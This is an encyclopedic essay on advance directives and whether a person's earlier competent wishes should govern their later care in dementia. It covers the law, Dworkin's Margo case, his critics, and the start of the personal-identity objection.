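# Advance directives and the authority of a person's earlier self over their later self

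## Advance directives and how a patient can come to conflict with one

An advance directive is a statement a person makes, while still able to decide, about how others should treat them later or who should then decide for them. Most directives concern medical care. Illness often leaves people unable to choose while there are still decisions to make about their treatment. A man in a coma cannot refuse a ventilator, and a woman with late Alzheimer's disease may not be able to follow an explanation of surgery. In most legal systems, patients who can decide for themselves may refuse treatment, even if it would save their lives. *Eudaimonia and well-being*, a paper on directives in dementia, describes the directive as extending this right to a time when the patient can no longer voice a refusal.

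A patient can come into conflict with an advance directive if they are awake when it applies and seem to want something other than what it says. The later self then bears the consequences of the earlier self's instruction, which can include death. Philosophers and lawyers have argued since at least the 1980s about which self's wishes should prevail.

### Types of directive

A living will gives instructions about medical treatment. The lawyer Luis Kutner introduced the term in a proposal for the Indiana Law Journal, Kutner (1969), *Due Process of Euthanasia*. By late 1975, before any state had a living will statute, physicians, churches and schools had handed out an estimated 750,000 model living wills, though nobody knew how many people had signed one. California passed the first statute in 1976, and other states followed over the next decade. These statutes let doctors withhold treatment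 based on a living will without first going to court or risking legal penalty. Indiana passed its statute in 1985, only after the Catholic Archdiocese of Indianapolis dropped its opposition and opponents in the state senate won a provision for people who want every possible life-prolonging treatment.

Patients can use a living will to request treatment as well as refuse it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* gives an example of each. One clause reads "Do not prolong my life if I enter persistent vegetative state"; in the other, a patient who calls himself a fighter tells doctors not to stop life-sustaining treatment whatever happens to him. Requests have less legal force than refusals. For example, according to the law blog Medical Futility (2026), the health care decisions law Oklahoma passed in 2026 allows clinicians and hospitals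 to turn down a request for treatment, though they must keep treating the patient until a transfer to another provider.

A durable power of attorney for health care appoints someone to make decisions for the patient instead of specifying treatments. A typical clause might read: "I appoint my sister to make health care decisions for me whenever I cannot make them myself." It is called "durable" because it stays in force when the person who granted it loses the ability to decide, which is when a patient needs it. An ordinary power of attorney lapses at that point. Many people sign both kinds of advance directive, and Porteri (2018), in *Advance directives as a tool to respect patients' values and preferences*, recommends the combination for people with early Alzheimer's disease. Instructions written years ahead tend to be abstract, and their author cannot know what treatments will exist, but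 a trusted relative can adapt them to the patient's actual situation.

A psychiatric advance directive covers treatment during a future mental health crisis. An older Utah form, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, is typical. The signer's declaration applies once a court or two physicians find that the signer can no longer take in and weigh information, or express a choice, well enough to consent to or refuse treatment. It can cover convulsive treatment, psychoactive medication and a stay of up to 17 days in a mental health facility. Someone with bipolar disorder might use it to accept a drug that worked in their last episode and refuse one that did not.

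American law is starting to group these documents together. The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act* (2023) is a model for state law, and Delaware, Utah and Oklahoma have passed versions of it. The version in the Delaware Code defines an advance directive as a power of attorney for health care, a health care instruction, or both, and the term includes mental health directives. Porteri notes that the legal status of a directive, if it has any, differs from country to country.

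### Capacity, and when a directive takes effect

Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision, so a patient can have it for one choice and lack it for another at the same time. A man with moderate dementia may be unable to compare two courses of chemotherapy but still able to say which daughter he trusts to choose for him. A diagnosis therefore does not determine whether he has capacity. The Cape Gazette's *Five Things to Know About the New Law* reports that, under Delaware's new statute, capacity can vary with the type of decision and the focus is on what the patient can do.

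While a patient has capacity for a decision, the doctor asks the patient instead of following the directive. Similarly, an appointed decision-maker in Delaware gains authority only once the patient lacks capacity. Psychiatric directives often require a more formal step before they take effect, because a patient in crisis may be talking, walking about and objecting. Under section 137.011 of the Texas Civil Practice and Remedies Code, a declaration about mental health treatment applies only if a court believes that the patient is incapacitated.

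A person with capacity can revoke a directive. The same Texas form lets its author cancel all or part of the document, and the cancellation takes effect when the author communicates it to the attending physician or another provider. Otherwise the declaration lasts three years, or longer if the author is incapacitated when that period ends. The author cannot revoke it while incapacitated. According to a bill analysis for the Washington State Legislature, authors of mental health directives in Washington also cannot revoke them while incapacitated, unless they wrote into the document that they keep the power to revoke throughout a crisis. Under the 2023 uniform act, as a 2026 bill in the Hawaii State Legislature describes it, authors keep that power unless they include an optional "Ulysses clause", which gives it up during an episode they have specified (a self-binding directive).

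These rules set a single cutoff in what is often a gradual decline. In Texas, a patient can revoke the declaration by telling a doctor, but only until a court finds the patient incapacitated.

### Substituted judgment, best interests and the usual order

Directives rarely foresee everything, so someone usually has to decide on the patient's behalf. The law has two standards for these decisions. Under substituted judgment, the decision-maker chooses what the patient would have chosen if they had capacity, and under best interests, what is good for the patient. Courts have mostly used best interests when they knew little about the individual, so they have tended to interpret it generically, as freedom from pain, comfort and the recovery of function. But the standard doesn't require a generic interpretation. A decision-maker who knows that a patient's garden matters most to her can count it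 among her interests.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the order in which the law usually applies these tools:

1. If there is a directive with instructions, follow it.
2. If there is none, use substituted judgment, working from what the patient said, chose and valued.
3. If that is impossible, because the patient never had capacity or left no trace of their views, use best interests.

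The argument for this order has two steps. Doctors must ordinarily accept a competent patient's choice even when they think it bad for the patient, so autonomy outranks benefit. The reason for that ranking still applies after the patient loses capacity, because others can carry out the choice the patient made or reconstruct the one they would have made. Philosophers use the term "precedent autonomy" for the claimed right to have one's earlier competent decisions respected after one can no longer decide. Reconstruction is less reliable in practice. Porteri cites studies in which surrogates' judgments of what patients wanted were often wrong. She thinks written instructions would help, but grants that evidence for this is lacking.

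The order is easy to defend for permanently unconscious patients, for whom the courts first developed directives and substituted judgment. Someone in a persistent vegetative state does not enjoy, fear or want anything, so following their earlier instructions causes no harm they could feel and overrides no newer wish.

Dementia and stroke are different because they can take away capacity but leave a patient awake for years. The encyclopedia's example is a woman who identifies deeply with her intellect, regards life with dementia as degrading and writes that she does not want doctors to prolong it. When she develops dementia, she loses her pride in her intellect and, with it, her wish not to go on living in this state. She likes gardening and music, and she may still be attached to the people around her. Staying alive now serves her interests, though they are fewer and simpler than before.

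A decision-maker who strictly follows the usual order never considers those interests when there is a clear directive, because the directive comes first and best interests comes third. Moving to substituted judgment would not obviously help, since what a patient like this would decide if she had capacity is ambiguous. She would refuse treatment, as the directive says, if regaining capacity also restored her old pride in her intellect, but she may well accept it if she regained only the power to reason and kept her present tastes and attachments. This ambiguity hardly matters for an unconscious patient, who has no present tastes to keep.

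People also disagree about what the earlier self loses if her directive is overridden. Some say she loses autonomy, because she made a choice that others ought to heed. Others say she loses well-being, because her life as a whole goes worse if it ends in a way she despised. Those who appeal to autonomy can concede that treatment would be better for the patient and still oppose it, while those who appeal to well-being have to weigh the benefit of treatment to the patient now against the benefit to her life as a whole of following the directive.

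### The case of Margo

Most of the philosophical debate draws on the case of Margo, a 55-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease. Andrew Firlik met her as a medical student and published a short account of her in the Journal of the American Medical Association in 1991. As Carter (2022) retells it in *Advance Directives*, she painted the same picture every day, read through her mystery novel in what looked like random order and did not seem able to remember people's names. She also listened to music, and Firlik called her "undeniably one of the happiest people I have known." According to Milford (2025) in *Losing persons*, Firlik himself was asking about Margo's sense of self, and what remains of a person who forms no new memories while the old ones fade.

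Firlik did not report that Margo had an advance directive. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined one for her. In a 1986 article, *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, he had asked whether a competent person can rule out later treatment even if he pleads for it once he has dementia. He returned to the question in his 1993 book *Life's Dominion*, using Margo as the example. He supposed that years earlier, while fully competent, she had signed a formal document saying that if she developed Alzheimer's disease, she should get no treatment for any other serious, life-threatening illness. He also considered a document that went further and asked that someone kill her as soon and as painlessly as possible. Dworkin concluded that her earlier wishes should govern, but many of his readers have disagreed.

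Later retellings often add that Margo has pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure. In *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients*, Bae (2018) has her refuse treatment in advance because dementia would take away her self-awareness and ability to plan. A footnote explains that these reasons came from an essay prompt. Bae's Margo also says that she enjoys her life and wants the treatment. Firlik describes her as content, which is some evidence that living is good for her, but he does not report that she expressed any view about medical care. Her contentment is also one student's impression, though a strong one.

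The conflict Dworkin imagined has since occurred. *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia* describes a Dutch woman, under the name Mrs. Cornel, who had watched her mother spend twelve years in a nursing home with Alzheimer's disease. After receiving the same diagnosis, she wrote a directive asking for euthanasia if she ever had to enter a nursing home and leave her husband, and she confirmed it a year before her death. In 2016, when Mrs. Cornel was 74, the geriatrician Marinou Arends ended her life. By then Mrs. Cornel could no longer confirm the request and did not seem to understand what was about to happen. Prosecutors charged Arends with terminating life on request and, in the alternative, with murder. A district court acquitted her of both, and the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2020.

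### Three situations

Margo and Mrs. Cornel had permanently lost capacity. A patient in this position will never regain the competence to judge whether others did right by her. Her earlier instructions conflict with her present enjoyment or distress, and nobody can ask the competent person who wrote them how she would weigh the two now.

Patients who lose capacity temporarily, as under anesthesia, in delirium, or in a psychotic or manic episode, raise a different problem. Carter reports that substituted judgment is the accepted standard for such patients, whereas philosophers dispute which standard applies to permanent decline. One plausible reason is that a patient who objects during a crisis was competent before it and, after recovering, can thank the doctors or complain, and can rewrite the directive before the next episode.

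In the remaining situation, a person's values change while they keep capacity. Bae gives two examples of illness causing such a change: a busy father who resolves after a heart attack to spend more time at home with his children, and a patient with terminal cancer who cashes in his savings to travel the world. If either had signed a directive before his values changed, the law would let him revoke it, so his later wishes would prevail. Yet his values may have changed as much as Margo's did. The father differs from Margo in having kept capacity, so it matters a good deal why capacity should determine whether a person's later wishes override their directive.

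It can also be hard to tell which situation a person is in. Engelhart (2023) reported on Diane Norelius, an 81-year-old Iowa widow with about $4 million. After her husband died, she had asked her daughter Juli to manage her money. Some years later she fell in love with a retired horseshoer, began to dress like him and saw less of her friends. In the spring of 2017 a nurse practitioner called her cognitive tests normal. That September a doctor diagnosed dementia, and around the same time she dissolved the trust through which Juli managed her assets. "I want to be able to be my own person before I die," she told her daughters. They thought her too sick to know what she wanted and asked a court to make them her guardians. She seemed "completely lucid" to the lawyer she hired.

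## The argument that the earlier self decides, and the objections to each premise

Dworkin thought that Margo's doctors should follow the directive he imagined for her and let her die of an illness they could cure. This looks like a choice between respecting her decision and being kind to her, but Dworkin denied that the two conflict. By the time of *Life's Dominion* he had one argument from her autonomy and another from her own good, and both favored the directive. Between them they need three premises:

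1. The right to autonomy protects people's ability to shape their lives by their own values. It does not depend on their being good judges of their own welfare.
2. A patient with serious dementia has lost that ability, so nothing the patient now wants can cancel a decision they made while they had it.
3. People have interests in how their lives go as a whole. These interests survive when a patient forgets them, and they outweigh the patient's interest in pleasant experiences.

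The argument from autonomy rests on premises 1 and 2, and the argument from Margo's good rests on premise 3. The autonomy argument also assumes that a decision can stay in force after the person who made it no longer wants what they chose. Dworkin defended that assumption with three stories about a Jehovah's Witness. He also assumed that the signer and the patient are the same person, and he accepted that many of his conclusions would fail if they were not.

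### Premise 1: autonomy protects a life shaped by one's own values

Most societies let adults make poor investments and smoke in private. One explanation, which Dworkin called the evidentiary view, is that people usually know their own interests better than others do, so they fare better in the long run if they make their own choices. On this view, Margo's directive would carry little weight, because when she signed it she was judging a condition she had never been in and in which her preferences were bound to change. Her present wishes would also carry little weight, because a woman who can no longer follow an argument is unlikely to know her interests better than her doctors do.

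Dworkin rejected the evidentiary view because the right to autonomy covers choices that people consider bad for themselves. For example, many smokers agree that they would be better off stopping, and a patient may refuse treatment he knows he needs because he thinks other people need it more. Dworkin assumed that others must respect both choices, though neither person is doing what he thinks is best for himself.

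The evidentiary view can accommodate some of these examples. Hawkins (2014), in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, notes that John Stuart Mill, the view's most famous defender, supported a general policy because of what is usually true. Leaving smokers alone could be the best general policy even if some of them would be better off if forced to quit. The self-sacrificing patient is harder to accommodate. He has not misjudged his welfare or given in to temptation, and it seems odd to say that doctors should respect his refusal because patients tend to know what is good for them.

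Dworkin's alternative is the integrity view. He wrote that autonomy lets us "lead our own lives rather than being led along them", by making each of us responsible for living according to some coherent sense of character and conviction. The integrity view does not require people to do this consistently, and few do. A man can be fanatical about his health and still smoke. The right to autonomy protects people's capacity to direct their lives by a scheme of values, however well they use it. On this view, a living will is a central example of what autonomy is for, since its author is deciding what kind of life she wants to have led.

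Seana Shiffrin objected that this leaves out the exercise of one's own will, which matters in itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she sees this control over one's experiences through one's own choices as a key point of autonomy. A woman with advanced dementia who insists on her red cardigan, or refuses to get into the bath, exercises that control whether or not the cardigan has any place in a scheme of values. While she can still make such choices, others have a reason to heed them, and her present interests can override her earlier ones. *Advance decisions in dementia* similarly argues that patients keep some right to decide for themselves because of the "sense of liberty" it gives them.

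Defenders of Dworkin can agree that control over one's experiences matters and still hold that living by one's values matters far more. That ranking is plausible for someone who can do both. But Margo can no longer live by her values, so they need a further argument for why that lost ability should outrank the control she still has over her experiences. Shiffrin's objection, however, is stronger for a patient who asks to live than for a contented patient who has expressed no wish about treatment, and Margo, as Firlik describes her, is closer to the contented patient.

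### Whether a decision can outlast the wish behind it

A right to decide is normally a right to have other people respect one's present decision. To show that it can also cover past decisions, Dworkin imagined a Jehovah's Witness who signs a formal document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later weakens and asks for one. He then needs a transfusion to survive, and he asks for it. Dworkin varied the man's state of mind:

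| State of mind when he asks for blood | What he will think later | Dworkin's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Competent | Left open | Give the blood |
| Deranged by an accident | He recovers and is appalled | Withhold it |
| Competent | He is appalled tomorrow | Give the blood |

The man's competent plea shows that a later decision can cancel an earlier one, and there are two possible explanations. The document may only ever have been evidence of what he would want when the time came, and his plea is better evidence. If so, precedent autonomy is an illusion. Or the plea may cancel the document because he is exercising the same right again. Both explanations lead to giving him the blood, so we can't use this case to choose between them.

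The case of a Jehovah's Witness who signed a document refusing blood transfusions, but pleads for one while deranged, is meant to test what gives the document its authority. If it is only evidence of his present wishes, the doctors may transfuse him, because he plainly wants the blood. They may not if cancelling the document takes a fresh exercise of autonomy, since he is incapable of one. Dworkin thought the transfusion would violate the man's autonomy, at least where the doctors are confident that he will recover and regard having been transfused as much worse than dying. He also distinguished this man, who is demanding blood, from a sleeping Witness, who can still be said to object to it.

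The third case tests whether the man's later regret is itself a reason for the doctors to refuse the transfusion. Here he is competent and finds, with death close, that he wants to live, though everyone knows he will be appalled tomorrow. Dworkin would give him the blood. He counted yielding to temptation as an exercise of autonomy, because the man still has the general capacity to live by his convictions but fails to use it. Dworkin inferred that regret is not itself a reason to refuse in the derangement case either, and matters there only because it confirms that the man never changed his mind while he was competent.

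The inference fails because the third case shows only that future regret is not enough to override a competent choice. Regret might still matter when there is no competent choice to override. All three verdicts fit a rule that doctors follow the earlier decision whenever the patient has lost the relevant capacity, but they also fit a rule that doctors follow it only when the patient will later recover that capacity. The rules differ only for patients who will never recover, and those are the patients with dementia. A person could reasonably hold the second rule, since the Witness will have to live with what his doctors did to him, whereas Margo will never again be able to object. Dworkin rejects it on the grounds that people who care about the shape of their lives also care about the ending, whether or not they will be able to judge it. But that reason comes from the integrity view, and the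 Witness cases add no support for it.

Vogelstein, in *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives*, explains the derangement case differently. He argues that the man still objects to blood while deranged, just as people keep their desires while they sleep. Nothing else, in his view, sensibly explains why the man will object again when he recovers. Doctors who refuse him blood are then honoring a desire he still has. If the objection had vanished and a matching one later appeared by coincidence, Vogelstein thinks the doctors should give him the blood. A patient whose dementia has permanently destroyed the values behind her directive has no dormant desire to honor, so the derangement case is no guide to her treatment.

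This would explain why people who disagree about dementia can agree about the Witness. Carter would overrule Margo's directive but agrees with Dworkin that doctors should refuse to give a delirious Witness a transfusion that the Witness is certain to regret. Vogelstein's explanation also leaves directives a good deal of authority. He thinks only a fairly small proportion of incapacitated patients have truly lost the desires behind their directives, and he would still follow the directives of patients who are unconscious, are delirious, or have moderate dementia.

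Vogelstein also argues directly against precedent autonomy. In his example, Jim orders a car in blue, a color that stands for everything he considers good and holy. The next day an illness permanently destroys his color vision and all his memories and concepts of color. When the dealer calls Jim's wife to confirm the paint, Jim no longer has any desire that a blue car would satisfy or frustrate. Vogelstein thinks that she does not violate Jim's autonomy if she lets the order for blue lapse, and that the same is true of not following the directive of a patient like Margo.

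He built the example to answer the philosopher John K. Davis, who had suggested that past desires seem irrelevant only because a newer desire has usually replaced them. For example, a man who used to want to attend every Red Sox game now wants to spend some evenings with his family. Jim has no newer desire, yet his old one still seems irrelevant.

But Jim, unlike someone who writes a dementia directive, never considered what should happen if he stopped caring about blue. Vogelstein admits that some people's intuitions may shift if Jim foresees the illness and leaves instructions. He replies that what a desire is about should not affect whether it counts, and that people are biased because they want to believe their own directives will bind others. The point about bias is fair, but the first reply will not persuade someone who holds the integrity view, because Dworkin required an actual past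 decision that considered the patient's present circumstances. Jim's original order does not meet that condition, so Dworkin need not say that it binds Jim's wife.

The same condition makes the argument from autonomy narrower than the usual legal order. A family may persuade a judge that their father, who loved physical activity, would not have wanted to live without it. For Dworkin, this is only evidence about the father's best interests. It does not invoke his right to autonomy, because that is a right to construct his own life, and here his family would be constructing one that seems to suit him. Most people with dementia have never made a decision of the required kind, so precedent autonomy does not apply to their care.

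Dworkin called the consequences of his argument "austere" for patients who have refused treatment in writing. On his view, if such a patient later begs for the treatment, his right to autonomy requires others to deny his plea. Dworkin allowed that they might be unable to do so, and that they might have other good reasons to treat him, but he insisted that such reasons override the patient's autonomy rather than serve it.

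### Premise 2: the patient has lost the capacity that autonomy protects

The capacity in this premise is broader than decision-making capacity. Dworkin agreed that the ability to make a particular decision matters for other purposes, but he thought the right to autonomy depends on a single overall judgment about whether the patient can still see particular decisions as parts of a life organized around his own convictions.

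For Dworkin, autonomy requires the capacity to give structure to a continuing life. Someone with mild dementia often still has this capacity. If his choices are reasonably stable and in character, and no more inconsistent than other people's, he is still in charge of his life. He has lost the capacity if his demands systematically contradict one another or reflect no coherent character. Brief recoveries do not restore it. Dworkin thought it a mistake to say that a patient has autonomy periodically if he becomes lucid from time to time but wants something different, or even contradictory, on each occasion.

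Dworkin's standard can give different results from the law. A man who cannot follow a complicated medical decision may lack the legal capacity to make it but keep his general capacity for integrity. Dworkin's argument then gives his earlier wishes no special authority over his present ones. A woman in a lucid interval might have legal capacity for a simple choice and still, on Dworkin's view, be unable to cancel her advance directive.

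Dworkin also wrote that a patient has "perhaps" lost capacity if their choices are radically discontinuous with the values of their previous life. This sign is more questionable, because the father who put his children first after a heart attack also broke with his earlier values, and nobody takes that as evidence that he could no longer run his life. If a break with the past counts as evidence of lost capacity, then a patient's disagreement with their directive becomes a reason to ignore that disagreement.

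The best-known objection to this premise is Jaworska's *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), which accepts most of Dworkin's framework but denies that all patients with dementia fall below the threshold he needs. Dworkin had described autonomy as the ability to act out of genuine preference, character, conviction or a sense of self. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that description combines the ability to have convictions with the ability to work out how to act on them in complicated circumstances. Alzheimer's disease can destroy the second ability before the first. A woman in the middle stages of the disease may still believe that she ought to help people, but her short-term memory is too poor for her to keep track of who needs help or what she was about to do.

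Dworkin would treat this woman as no longer governing herself, and would base her care on her earlier values. For Jaworska, what matters is the woman's current convictions. Other people can supply the memory and planning she lacks, which is already part of a surrogate's job. If she once valued her independence above everything and now values her family, her attachment to her family should guide the decision whether to keep her alive.

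Jaworska therefore has to separate valuing something from merely wanting it. Carter reports three marks of valuing. First, people think their values are correct, so they can usually offer some reason for holding them and would regard losing them as a mistake, whereas a person who stops wanting ice cream has not made a mistake. Second, people's values affect their self-worth, so they may feel proud when they live up to them and ashamed when they don't. Third, people want their values to be realized whether or not they experience the result. A mother who values her son's happiness wants him to be happy even if she will never hear news of him.

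None of Jaworska's marks of valuing requires a view of one's life as a whole, so many people whom Dworkin would exclude can meet them. It is less clear that Margo does. Firlik's account doesn't show whether she took pride in her painting or thought it worth doing apart from the pleasure. If she only enjoyed it, she had desires but no values in Jaworska's sense. Dworkin's argument would then still apply to her, and Jaworska's objection would instead cover someone like the woman who lives for her family.

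Carter constructs a possible reply for Dworkin. Patients with dementia may express values, but on this reply others need to respect only genuine values, which come from critical reflection on one's life. Someone who announces new values under a powerful hallucinogenic drug would not want others to hold him to them. Dementia also alters the mind, so it might produce values that do not really belong to the patient. But the comparison has the same weakness as the example of the deranged Witness. The person can disown what he said once the drug wears off, whereas patients with dementia do not usually recover.

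Carter also argues that Dworkin cannot give a satisfactory account of what makes a value genuine. If genuine values must fit a fixed story about one's life, ordinary growth looks like a failure. At 18, Carter sang in a band and was certain that her life would be incomplete without a chance at a career in music, but she no longer thinks so. A white supremacist who drops his creed when he sees the evidence against it has lost nothing worth keeping. If the story may develop, however, Margo's contentment is one more development, and dementia does not interrupt the story.

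An intermediate position is that a change counts as part of a person's story if she had some grasp of what she was giving up, but not if an illness simply removed it. Franklin-Hall (2024) defends a view of this kind in *Remaining True to Ourselves*. He holds that a value the patient can no longer understand keeps some authority because she never revised it, but he also gives weight to what she cares about now. Dworkin could use this distinction to explain why Carter's change of career differs from dementia, but not to show that the patient's present concerns count for nothing.

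Franklin-Hall also objects that Dworkin and Jaworska both set a threshold above which only a patient's present outlook has authority and below which her former values regain it. His example is Ms. Bell, who once cared a great deal about keeping heirlooms in the family and now, with fairly advanced dementia, happily gives them to neighbors. Jaworska's later work lowers her threshold from valuing to caring, meaning a sustained pattern of emotional attachment. If Ms. Bell still cares about other things at 85, such as making people happy, then on this account her old wish about the heirlooms is irrelevant to her interests. If by 88 she no longer cares about anything in this sense, the old wish applies again. Anyone who foresaw her decline could therefore have predicted when she was 85 that keeping the heirlooms would become good for her three years later.

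Dworkin turns to former values sooner, so he largely avoids this oddity, but only by ignoring what Ms. Bell cares about at 85. Franklin-Hall's example suggests that the authority of an old value should depend on what has happened to that value, and it seems irrelevant whether the patient still cares about unrelated things.

### Premise 3: critical interests survive and outweigh experiential ones

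Even if the autonomy argument fails, Dworkin could still argue from what is good for Margo. He distinguished experiential interests from critical interests. Experiential interests are in having enjoyable experiences, such as Margo's pleasure in her music, and avoiding bad ones. Critical interests are in having what one values come about, whether or not one experiences it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a sailor's interest in the survival of a beautiful wooden boat.

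In Carter's account of *Life's Dominion*, Margo can no longer think about how to make her life as a whole more successful, so she has no present opinion about her critical interests. Dworkin thought she still has those interests, because they concern her whole life and not just the years with dementia. Hawkins quotes his comparison with the last scene of a play, which can affect the quality of everything before it. If Margo thought a final period of dementia would spoil her life, her life goes better if it ends sooner. A doctor who cared only about her good would then reach the same decision as one who cared only about her autonomy.

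The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser rejected the starting point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argued in 1986 that a surrogate has to decide how the patient's life should go from now on and cannot change the past, so there is no use in serving past interests. Treating the present Margo as though she still wanted what the earlier Margo wanted will not help either of them, though it may be sad that the earlier Margo did not get it. Dresser allowed that dignity and privacy are arguably essential to an ordinary competent person's well-being, but in a passage that Franklin-Hall quotes, she called it "nonsense" to say the same of many patients with severe mental impairments.

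The reply on Dworkin's behalf has two steps. The first is that critical interests, unlike experiential ones, do not depend on anyone's enjoyment, so others can still satisfy them later. Dresser is right that experiential interests are different, since giving a grown woman the dolls she longed for at six does not benefit her. But others can preserve the sailor's boat for his sake even after he has died. The second step is that the patient's old critical interests are still hers. She defined them herself, and they were her most important interests. If she has survived the illness as the same individual, they still are, even though she can no longer take an interest in them.

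The law professor Nancy Rhoden argued in 1990 that attending only to a patient's present self treats the patient as if she had never been competent. The Hastings Center's *Ethical Perspectives on Advance Directives for Dementia* endorses this argument.

One of Franklin-Hall's cases makes it easier to believe that some past interests survive. Mr. Amato, who has Alzheimer's disease, lives fairly contentedly in a care home. His children discover that he walks around the common areas half undressed and that the staff, seeing that he doesn't mind, have stopped giving him privacy. The children are upset because propriety used to be central to his idea of a dignified life. Many people would think the children have reason to be upset on his behalf, and that the staff should help him dress. If Dresser is right, the children have no such reason.

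But helping Mr. Amato dress deprives him of very little, whereas letting Margo die would deprive her of everything she now enjoys. Dworkin therefore has to show that her critical interests both survive and outweigh her experiential ones. The example of the sailor's boat doesn't show this, because preserving the boat takes nothing away from the sailor. Hawkins illustrates the difference with a patient she calls Rupina, who refused treatment in advance because she disliked the thought of her life ending in dementia. Rupina is now in the middle phase of Alzheimer's disease, is happy most of the time, and has told her caregivers that she is afraid of dying. If she catches pneumonia and they withhold antibiotics, she will understand that she is in danger and be frightened, and Dworkin would have to say that withholding them is still best for her.

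Hawkins thinks that antibiotics are best for Rupina. She accepts that people can admire the unity of a life much as they admire the unity of a novel, but denies that making a life more unified is, by itself, ever a reason to do something for the sake of the person living it. That Rupina formed her old desire autonomously does not show that fulfilling it would benefit her, because people sometimes achieve exactly what they reflectively wanted and find that, by their own lights, they are no better off. Hawkins does not say whether doctors should still follow the directive out of respect for Rupina's autonomy. If she is right, the conflict Dworkin hoped to remove, between respecting Rupina's autonomy and doing what is best for her, remains.

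Vogelstein adds that this part of Dworkin's case depends on two controversial claims, that critical interests exist and that they outweigh the interest in going on with a happy life. Some leading theories of well-being exclude critical interests. If well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain, for instance, following the directive cannot benefit a patient who is enjoying herself. Even people who accept critical interests will think that other interests sometimes outweigh them. Suppose that following a directive would mean a year of unrelenting agony before the patient died. There must be some amount of suffering that would outweigh her interest in how her life ends.

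Jaworska, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, also argues that a period of senility at the end can do only limited damage to an otherwise successful life, whereas survival is vital to the patient now. This seems right for Margo, whose earlier life remains much as it was whether she dies this year or in five years. It is less obviously right for someone like the Witness, whose whole life was organized around an ideal that the ending would violate.

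Dresser also doubts that the two kinds of interest can be separated as clearly as Dworkin's argument requires. As Carter reports her argument, many people take life one day at a time, and the line between their projects and their pleasures is blurred. Dresser would instead weigh the benefits and burdens of treatment for the patient as she is now. *Treatment Decisions for Dementia Patients* (Dresser, 2004) applies this approach to families deciding for relatives who left no clear directive. Dresser thinks others should not accept a family's refusal of oral antibiotics for someone with mild dementia who still enjoys many activities and relationships. Refusing major surgery or chemotherapy in moderate dementia is a much closer case, since the patient may not understand or remember why she is in pain. This approach accounts well for pain and enjoyment, but it less easily explains why Mr. Amato's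 children should care whether he is dressed, unless the reason is other people's feelings.

### Carter's alternative: what the patient authentically prefers now

Carter would replace the contest between autonomy and best interests with the question of what the patient authentically prefers. She adapts the philosopher John Christman's idea that a desire or value is authentic if the person would not deeply repudiate it after reflecting on it in a variety of circumstances. This reflection can be hypothetical, and Carter concludes that a decision-maker can do it for a patient who cannot, using the patient's behavior, moods and any statements.

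As with substituted judgment, the result depends on which Margo is imagined reflecting. Carter rules out the Margo who signed the directive because that Margo did not know what living with dementia would be like for her. Carter chooses the present Margo, with only the power of reflection added. This Margo is consistently happy and would be unlikely to reject her contentment and far more likely to feel alienated from the directive, so on this view doctors should give her the antibiotics.

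Carter still gives weight to directives. Suppose Margo had also refused resuscitation, partly to avoid living longer with dementia and partly because it rarely works in frail people and she wanted to die peacefully. Her happiness undermines the first reason but not the second, so doctors should respect the refusal unless she has become less averse to pain and risk. Similarly, if a patient refused a treatment because it was likely to leave her incontinent, her carers should assume that she still minds incontinence unless something suggests otherwise, such as a few episodes that did not seem to bother her. Because this depends on knowing why people refused, Carter wants anyone drawing up a directive to discuss their reasons.

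Dworkin could object to Carter's choice of which Margo to imagine. Carter sets aside a Margo without dementia because she will never exist, but neither will a Margo with dementia who can reflect on her directive. If being able to reflect also revived Margo's concern for her life as a whole, she might side with the directive. Carter grants that this is conceivable but answers that the decision-maker should go by the evidence, and that Margo shows no sign of such a concern. That is a sensible rule for a doctor, but it limits what the thought experiment can establish, because Margo's lack of concern for her life as a whole may result from losing the ability to think about it. Dworkin and Carter disagree about whether that loss should count.

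He could also question whether Margo's persistent happiness is evidence of a settled disposition to go on living, as Carter believes. Her happiness shows that her life is pleasant for her, but it is less certain that it amounts to a preference about staying alive, since she may not think about death at all. Rupina, who says she is afraid of dying, would be a better case for Carter than Margo is.

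A more serious objection follows from Dworkin's insistence on actual decisions. Carter's decision-maker reflects on the patient's behalf, builds a set of preferences for her and asks what a reasonable person with those preferences would choose. Carter accepts that different decision-makers may reach different answers in hard cases. Dworkin would see this as other people making a life for the patient, which the right to autonomy is supposed to prevent. Carter also worries about placing patients at the mercy of someone else's will, and she responds partly by tying the decision-maker to the patient's recorded reasons and observable behavior.

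Recorded reasons would settle some cases. If a woman refused antibiotics because she expected dementia to make her miserable, but she is now cheerful, her refusal rested on a mistaken forecast and even Dworkin could agree to treat her. But she may have written, like Rupina, that she knew she might be happy and did not want her life to end that way. Carter would still treat her, because she no longer holds that view. Dworkin would reply that she had already taken her future happiness into account when she refused.

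## Whether the earlier and later selves are the same person, and whether that matters

The arguments so far treat the woman who signed a directive and the woman with dementia as one person at two stages of her life. If they are two people, the signer was not deciding about her own future, and her right to refuse treatment gives her no more authority over the patient than over a stranger. Rebecca Dresser raised this objection in 1986. Persad (2018), in *Authority without identity*, quotes her as finding "no particular reason" why the earlier person should have more say than anyone else over what happens to the present one. According to *Descendants and Advance Directives* (2014), Allen Buchanan named the objection "the slavery argument" and David DeGrazia named it "the someone-else problem". In full, it goes like this:

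1. A person survives only while there is enough psychological continuity between the earlier and later stages of a life.
2. Severe dementia breaks that continuity.
3. So the patient is not the person who signed the directive.
4. Nobody may dispose of another person's life.
5. So the directive has no authority over the patient's treatment.

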